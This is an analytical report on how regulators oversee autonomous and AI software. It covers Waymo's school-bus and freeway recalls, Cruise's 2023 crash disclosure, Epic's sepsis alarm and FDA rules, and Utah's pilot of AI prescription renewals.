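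The published cause covers only some of the incidents. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. By the time of the filing, Austin knew of 20 illegal passes and Atlanta of six. Some of the other 14 may not have led to citations. But Atlanta's count began in May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and any pass before the August release must have had a different cause. Waymo also explained the Atlanta video differently at first, saying in October that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle (ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*).

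### After the fix

On 5 November Waymo assured the Austin district by letter that software updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that five more violations had followed and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Waymo's assurance and the lawyer's conclusion were both a little premature, because Waymo had only begun installing the fix on 5 November and some of the cars in those five cases may still have had the old software.

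Later incidents are better evidence that a problem remained. In early December Waymo brought two cars to a district car park and tested them for four hours with seven school buses. The district's transport director told Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that two or three more violations followed. The total reached 24 by mid-January. A car-park test can show whether a car recognises a bus, but it probably can't reproduce everything that happens on a busy road.

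One of the January incidents was unrelated to priority vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

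The car was not autonomous for that decision, because a person had mistakenly cleared it to go, turning a correct stop into a violation. Waymo's fix could therefore have worked as specified while its cars kept passing buses. The bus cameras record what the whole service does, including its remote staff, so checking their footage is closer to validation than testing the software alone.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo declared the remedy complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The news reports did not give the number of incidents. The two districts had publicly counted roughly 25 school bus passes before the end of the rollout and a handful after it.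 If most of NHTSA's cases are later ones, the agency either knows of many later passes that the districts had not reported by January or does not count all the earlier ones.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". This is consistent with the later incidents if they fell mainly between November and March. Even with schools closed for the summer, there were about 20 school weeks from April to early November. By the zero-failure bound used for crashes, 20 weeks without a citation put the 95% upper limit at about 0.15 a week, a tenth of Austin's earlier rate. The comparison holds only if the district still reviews its footage as thoroughly as before and Waymo's cars still meet as many buses.

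KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that the November updates made its cars "better than human drivers" around school buses. This claim is harder to check. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or nearly 200 per school week, and Waymo's 1.5 a week was about 0.8% of these. Its cars were therefore better than human drivers at that time only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters, but without a public figure nobody outside can make the comparison.

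Waymo also said it would welcome talks about how recall procedures should apply to software that companies keep updating (EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026)). The company has a point, because the procedures date from a time when fixing a defect meant replacing a part. However, NHTSA could separate the incidents before the remedy from those after it only because the recall had established a date for the remedy.

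### What officials can see and stop

American officials did not test Waymo's driving around school buses before the cars went into service. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve them in advance. Britain has legislated for prior approval of self-driving vehicles. The US federal standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights. On the school-bus recall form, Waymo left the fields for identifying a violated standard blank.

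| Instrument | What officials can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The company's statement that its vehicles meet federal standards | Nothing in advance |
| Crash-reporting order | Crashes, as the company describes them | Nothing directly, but a report can start an investigation |
| Defect investigation | Video, remote-assistance records, software changes and internal analyses | A defective system, if NHTSA establishes a defect and orders a recall |
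| Recall query | Similar records for the period after the remedy | Reliance on an inadequate remedy, if NHTSA obtains a new one |
| California permit | Evidence the state requires from the permit holder | Driverless operation in the state, wholly or in part |

The crash-reporting order does not require companies to tell NHTSA when a car passes a school bus without hitting anything, so NHTSA had to rely on television for those incidents. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that a report under the order did prompt the investigation into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

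Once NHTSA has opened an investigation, it can demand detailed records from the company. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, footage of any remote assistance, and an explanation of each decision the software made. It also asks for every relevant software change since March 2020, and any that Waymo might introduce in the next 120 days. A company that does not answer fully risks a penalty of $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million. These records give NHTSA much more information than a black-box test would, though Waymo still selects and explains them.

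The Austin school district demanded that Waymo suspend driving during school travel hours until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The city could not compel it either, because a 2017 Texas law prevents local governments from regulating automated vehicles. A newer Texas law requires a state authorisation that officials can suspend, but that requirement was not yet in force. That left fines, which at $300 each would total $7,200 for all 24 Austin violations. Clint Crowe, a Georgia legislator, pointed out in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* that most traffic penalties are fines or licence suspensions, and these cars have no driver whose licence a court could suspend.

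### Closed freeway lanes

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits, and in November 2026 it used that power to take Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July, lists 13 cases in which cars entered freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of planned closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Twelve of the 13 cases therefore happened on two days, as one would expect when cars running identical software repeatedly encounter the same closure.

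A passenger, Elliot Slade, described one such ride in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He said the car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police behind it, and that he thought he and his fiancée would die. Waymo gave him three free rides worth up to $40 each.

Waymo found that the software had not recognised the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, because in each case the software ranked a reasonable goal above a more important one. Showing that engineers have corrected one such ranking gives little assurance about the others.

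The remedy improved how cars recognised construction zones, gave those zones more weight and slowed cars when they might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all 3,871 affected systems by 29 June.

Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), from the car-news site AutoSpies, summarises the next recall filing, 26E086, which listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The DMV had publicly cited only two incidents, involving four cars. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that one tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. Even if Waymo counted every car separately, the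 DMV's public account left out at least seven of the filing's 11 incidents. The regulator may have known of them, but the public could not have worked out the total before Waymo filed.

The DMV imposed its restriction on 11 November and announced it on the 17th. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the latest incidents had followed an earlier restriction and corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The restriction will stay until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. This puts the burden of proof on Waymo, whereas at the federal level NHTSA has to establish a defect before it can order a recall. The DMV still depends on evidence from Waymo, but the cars stay off the freeway if that evidence is poor.

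The DMV's authority ends at the state line, but Waymo suspended freeway service in its other markets too. It filed the recall on 19 November, while still working on a final remedy (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026)). The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies. Keeping the cars off freeways is an effective stopgap. It is also easier for an outsider to check than a software update, because anyone who sees a driverless Waymo on a freeway knows that something is wrong.

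A second recall filed the same day concerned police directing traffic by hand. In May, a car stopped for an officer, lost sight of him behind passing traffic, drove on and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, so the public explanation came six months after the crash and about two weeks after the fix.

Waymo described the freeway episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that nobody was hurt. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the company called the recalls "standard steps" for a company expanding into more complex driving. Taking cars off freeways before anyone was injured counts in Waymo's favour, but 11 entries in six weeks, after two rounds of corrections, are hard to call isolated. Waymo's low overall crash rates do not show how safe its cars are on freeways, because the published comparisons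 exclude freeways.

### Cruise in October 2023

The DMV had used its permit power more severely against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The software wrongly registered a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

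The DMV said that Cruise met its officials the next day and showed them video only up to the first stop. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety.

Cruise maintained that it had shown the officials the whole video. In January 2024, lawyers Cruise had hired to investigate reported that employees had tried to play all of it over a faulty internet connection, but had not told the officials about the dragging, the most important fact. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive the officials.

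NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million because its first crash reports left out the dragging. California's Public Utilities Commission, which also licenses robotaxi services, fined it $112,500. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, but losing the permits probably mattered more. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

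The reporting order covered the Cruise crash, but the reports were incomplete. It did not cover Waymo's school-bus violations. In both cases officials learned what had happened from someone other than the company, and in Austin the evidence came from cameras that Waymo did not control. The DMV said it restricted Waymo in 2026 because of danger on the road, which may help explain why it barred Waymo only from freeways but took all of Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

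### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo said that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and cars waited in the road for answers.

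Suppose, for illustration, that cars ask remote workers for confirmation as a precaution, and that 20 workers can each answer two requests a minute. If ten requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises that to 60, the workers fall behind by 20 requests a minute, and after 15 minutes 300 cars are waiting and blocking streets.

The fault spanned two infrastructures that different bodies oversee. Electricity regulators examine why a substation failed, while NHTSA and the DMV look at the cars. The crash-reporting order would not reveal most of these stoppages, because a stalled car is not a crash. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue but reduce human checks on each crossing, though those checks can also fail, as the January school-bus case shows. To test the arrangement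 from outside, officials would need to know how many remote workers are on duty and how many requests they can handle, or run a drill with the signals switched off across a whole district.

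## A sepsis alarm, and medical software that changes after approval

A Waymo car may request help from a remote worker at an ambiguous junction. Hospital software more often sends its output to a clinician, who is supposed to catch its mistakes before they affect the patient. One widely used example is an alarm for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has it.

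Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it added a model that reads each patient's record every 15 minutes and calculates a sepsis score. The model uses logistic regression, a simple form of machine learning that adds up weighted items from the record. Epic derived the weights from 405,000 past patient encounters. When a score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital, staff get an alert. A clinician then decides what to do, so the alarm is not autonomous in the sense used here, unlike the AI that renews prescriptions in a Utah trial.

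By 2021, 170 Epic customers representing hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis prediction model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The evidence for the model came largely from confidential Epic documents that no journal had reviewed.

### What the Michigan researchers counted

In June 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which they described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis model. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

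| Hospitalisations | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis whom it caught, was 33% (843 of 2,552), so it missed two-thirds of the cases. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model was not much better than an alarm that picked the same number of patients at random, which would have caught 18% of cases and been right 7% of the time.

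Many of the correct alerts also gave staff no new information, since only 183 concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would have had to follow up about 38 alerts to find each patient its clinicians had overlooked.

Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, whereas Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

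Karandeep Singh, who led the research, explained the gap in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, but its figures measured something of little use to a hospital, which needs alerts about the patients its staff have missed.

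A later Michigan study supports this explanation. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the model was 87% accurate when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy probably came from signs in the record that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

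### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. It said each hospital has to tune the threshold for its own staff. It also said that customers have "complete transparency" into the model, and that in real use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

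The point about tuning is fair for the number of alerts, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, though it would also have missed more cases. But the AUC covers every threshold, so tuning cannot explain why it was so much lower than Epic's figure. Epic also had some evidence of benefit. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions research on 11,500 patients that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. This does not show that the alarm caused the reduction, but the Michigan study did not measure deaths.

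Nurses had noticed a problem before the researchers published. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses said there were too many. The new disease may have made the model less accurate. Many of the alerts may also have been correct, and the hospital too overstretched to respond to them.

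### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction. The new model consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records.

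There is more independent evidence on this version, and it is better. In 2025 Currey and Tarabichi tested it in emergency departments, and three more evaluations followed in 2026. The first, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), studied four health systems that were already using its alerts. The other two tested it without showing clinicians the scores: *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) and the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026).

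| Evaluation | Version | Hospital encounters | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the teams defined sepsis and set thresholds differently. Wong and colleagues' 2026 comparison is cleaner because they ran both versions on the same patients. The new version did better at all four health systems, but at least 74% of its alerts at each were false. This is partly because sepsis is uncommon, so even a small error rate among the many patients without it produces more false alerts than true ones.

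The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore catch a very different share of cases. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. At Michigan they made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the alarm caught about 42% of all cases there. Some of the excluded patients were probably so obviously ill that nobody needed an alarm.

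Tuttle and colleagues pointed out that a common evaluation method can make any such model look more accurate than it is. The software produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most evaluations count only each patient's highest score in a chosen period. With that method, there were six false alerts for every correct one. When the researchers judged predictions throughout the stay by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for every correct one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The hospitals had not retrained the tested version on their own patients, which may be why Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop.

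The two teams also disagree about silencing further alerts for a time after the first, a common remedy for excessive alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend it, but in Tuttle and colleagues' data an eight-hour silence reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm suppressed a later correct one. A hospital would have to test this remedy on its own patients before relying on it.

None of the three 2026 evaluations measured whether fewer patients died. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan paper, the new version was running in 731 hospitals, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

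### Why the FDA did not have to review it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Hospitals could nevertheless adopt the first sepsis model without an FDA review. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, a law of December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. Such software has to meet four conditions:

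1. It does not process medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It allows that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition makes the clinician the main check on exempt software. This condition is hard for a sepsis alarm to meet. The second version of the Epic model combines 66 items, and even a nurse who can see all of them cannot work out in a few minutes whether the score is right.

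In 2022 the FDA said in guidance that a risk score for a specific disease did not qualify for the exemption. Hundreds of hospitals were already using sepsis scores, and FDA guidance is not legally binding.

The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency deleted the statement about risk scores without first asking for public comment. Under the new guidance, software that gives a single recommendation still falls outside the exemption. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The agency can reverse this policy without a new law.

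In an example from its new guidance, the FDA (2026) says it will not enforce the rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software remains under FDA oversight if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours, when a clinician has less time to question it. A sepsis alarm that predicts a few hours ahead is closer to the second case, so the guidance probably does not exempt it from review.

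Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. That seems right for urgent alarms, but the change is substantial for slower risk scores, because a company may now sell one without showing the FDA that it works. The guidance also accepts a less detailed explanation of how the software reaches its recommendations. Clinicians are therefore the main check on more software than before, and they may have less information to check it with.

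### One update under a change control plan

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market because the manufacturer showed they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same. But developers of machine-learning software want to keep retraining it, and evidence about one version only partly supports the next, as with robotaxis.

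A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get permission for a change before making it. Congress authorised these plans in 2022. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

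Suppose a company has FDA authorisation for a sepsis alarm and wants to retrain it every year. The company would describe the planned modification narrowly, allowing itself to train the same type of model on newer records but not to add new kinds of data, extend the alarm to children or let it order treatment.

The impact assessment sets out what could go wrong and how the company will control it. Retraining might improve the alarm on average but make it worse for some patients, such as those with cancer, whose blood counts are often unusual. It might also produce more alerts than nurses can handle.

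The protocol sets tests for these worries. For example, it might require the company to compare both versions on 50,000 hospital stays that it did not use for training. The new version would have to catch at least as many cases as the old one without raising more alerts, and its sensitivity among cancer patients could not fall by more than five percentage points.

| | Old version | New version | Result |
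|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught, out of 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | 1,280 (64%) | Pass |
| Alerts | 6,000 | 5,800 | Pass |
| Cases caught among 200 cancer patients with sepsis | 110 (55%) | 92 (46%) | Fail |

The new version is better overall, but the company cannot install it under the plan. It has to correct the model and repeat the test, or ask the FDA to review the change separately. The number of patients matters as much as the criterion. With only 20 cancer patients, the same decline would have meant going from 11 cases to about nine, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

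If the new version had passed every test, the company could have installed it and informed its users without another submission to the FDA. The FDA checks the plan, but the company runs the tests and decides whether the software has passed. This is reasonable when the criteria are precise. A plan that promised only "comparable performance" would also let the company decide what counts as comparable.

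Few manufacturers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and 43, or 5.4%, had a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the researchers considered this a missed opportunity and could not identify what kept manufacturers from using the plans. The plans were new in 2023, so the share may grow. Some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their products.

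The researchers looked for four elements in the plans: a list of modifications, a testing protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. They found all four in 72% of the plans. Among the plans that included notification, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, and only 33% used a message in the software. A doctor who has learned from experience how far to trust one version could easily miss a change in the instructions and trust the next version just as much.

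When each hospital retrains its own copy of a sepsis model, a test at one hospital is only indirect evidence about the copy at another, so somebody would have to run the protocol at every site.

### Who notices when the software gets worse

Manufacturers must report adverse events to the FDA, but this requirement works poorly when an alarm fails to go off. If a patient dies of sepsis without an alert, the death looks like a missed diagnosis, and staff may not think to report a faulty device. To detect the fault, someone has to compare alerts with outcomes across many patients.

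That comparison is difficult even for a hospital that tries to make it. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician orders cultures and antibiotics. An alarm can prompt those orders and so help make its own prediction come true. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that this might have inflated their 2026 results, though the rate of sepsis at their four sites had not changed noticeably. A silent test avoids the problem, but a hospital that already depends on the alarm cannot easily silence it to run the test.

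In a national survey that Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues published in 2025, only about 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models said they had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and only 44% said they had tested them for bias. Well-funded hospitals were more likely to run these tests, so models get the least scrutiny at the hospitals with the fewest people to spot a failure.

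The FDA has no general system for tracking how AI devices perform after authorisation. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure real-world performance, and Congress has told it to report on whether it needs new legal powers. *AI as health care*, by Scott, Prebula and Kontos, lists new frameworks for such evaluation among the agency's priorities for 2026, but describes them as "yet to come". Some of those involved argue that the FDA's existing powers are enough. The agency can demand reports from manufacturers, but a system that applies only to devices would not cover exempt software.

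### Colonoscopy without the AI

If neither the manufacturer nor the regulator notices that a model is failing, the clinician has to. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* raised the possibility that working with AI makes clinicians less able to notice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced machine-learning software in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the live video during the examination. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

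The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) was probably not due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

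After the software arrived, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor used it, so doctors did not simply keep the easy cases for themselves. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI or never use it, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the decline. Critics pointed to the workload. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of equal length, and hurried or tired doctors miss more. Three months also seems a short time for experts to lose a skill they had practised for years.

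Results from the examinations done with AI partly support the critics. Doctors found adenomas in about 25% of them, which is also below the 28% found before the software arrived, although randomised trials have generally found that such software helps doctors find more. This suggests that conditions or patients had changed in ways that affected every examination. But the difference is small enough to be chance, and doctors who expect the software to find growths might search less carefully whether or not it is on.

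The study therefore makes loss of skill plausible but does not establish it. The decline fits Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills they no longer practise. But because it appeared within three months, it looks more like a change in attention than a loss of ability, though the difference hardly matters to a patient whose doctor misses an adenoma.

It matters more for regulation, because the exemption for decision-support software relies on clinicians being able to judge recommendations independently. A clinician who searches less carefully, or who has dismissed seven false sepsis alerts out of eight, is a weaker check than the exemption relies on. Researchers also measure such software against clinicians, so if unaided doctors get worse, the software will look better by comparison even if it has not improved.

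Hospitals can find out whether this is happening to their own staff. The Polish centres could detect the decline only because they kept doing some examinations without AI and recorded the results. Other hospitals could do the same on a few days each month, which would also give their doctors practice. But patients examined on those days would go without software that might have found an adenoma.

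## Utah's trial of AI that renews prescriptions

Utah is testing software that would decide by itself whether to renew a prescription, with doctors' involvement reduced in stages. A sepsis alarm, by contrast, leaves the decision to a clinician. The software, from the New York start-up Doctronic, uses a large language model, a machine-learning system that produces text. The pilot began in December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The state announced it on 6 January 2026.

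State and federal rules reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah allowed the pilot through a regulatory sandbox, in which officials waive particular rules for a limited time so that a company can try a product under supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office, which runs the sandbox, can waive a rule only together with the agency that regulates the industry, here the Division of Professional Licensing. Earlier sandbox agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and software that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

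The argument for a sandbox is that nobody can learn how well software renews prescriptions while the law forbids it to do so. Patients bear the risk during the trial, so their safety depends heavily on who monitors the software and what those monitors can see.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, all parties signed it in October 2025. It lists 192 drugs. Most are common long-term medicines such as blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants, inhalers and contraceptives, but the list also includes blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. It excludes injectables and controlled substances, such as opioids and the usual ADHD medicines. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30,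 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug or change a dose. Doctronic initially charged $4 per renewal.

A renewal goes through five steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a national database that shows which prescriptions the patient has filled.
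4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The software applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

The AI system must refer a case to a doctor when Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, when the patient's answers conflict, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a doctor.

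### When doctors stop approving each renewal

The contract requires a doctor to approve every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they take. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every renewal after the software has issued it. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs and that the AI would then handle that class alone, but the contract contains no such rule.

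Counting patients overall is a much weaker check than counting prescriptions by class. With 192 drugs, 250 patients average little more than one per drug, and most will be taking the commonly prescribed ones. The first phase could end without a doctor having checked a single renewal for some drugs.

If there were no serious errors among 250 patients, the zero-failure bound used for robotaxis would put the 95% upper limit on the serious error rate at 1.2%, or about one patient in 83. If there were none among all 1,250 patients, the limit would be about one in 400. The later sampling would also often miss rare errors. If the software issued ten dangerous renewals in a month, a 5% sample would have a 60% chance of including none of them.

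In April 2026 the state added that Doctronic must show consistent safety in each phase before starting the next (Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026)). The contract names the measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Officials must therefore decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

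The pilot has moved more slowly than the publicity suggested. Seven months after the launch, it was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. No drug or class of drugs had moved to renewal without a doctor's prior approval, so the system was not yet autonomous. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, nevertheless reported in July that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor. The contract's first term ended in October 2026, and the state could extend it once, by up to a year.

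### Five months of results

In May the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages without the number of cases. The percentages have different denominators, so converting them to a common one makes them easier to compare.

| Out of every 100 requests | Number | Doctor's view |
|---|---|---|
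| AI recommended renewal | 72 | Agreed with about 66 (91%), wanted more information for about 6 (9%) |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 28 | Agreed with about 19 (69%), thought about 9 too cautious (31%) |

The doctors therefore agreed with the software in about 85 of 100 cases. If "too cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription, the doctors would have renewed about 74 of the 100. Software that approved every request would have agreed with them 74% of the time, so Doctronic's system did better than that, though by less than a reader might expect from the 91% figure.

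The sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare noted. If there were 250 requests, for example, the AI recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% interval around the 91% figure runs from about 86% to 94%. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors.

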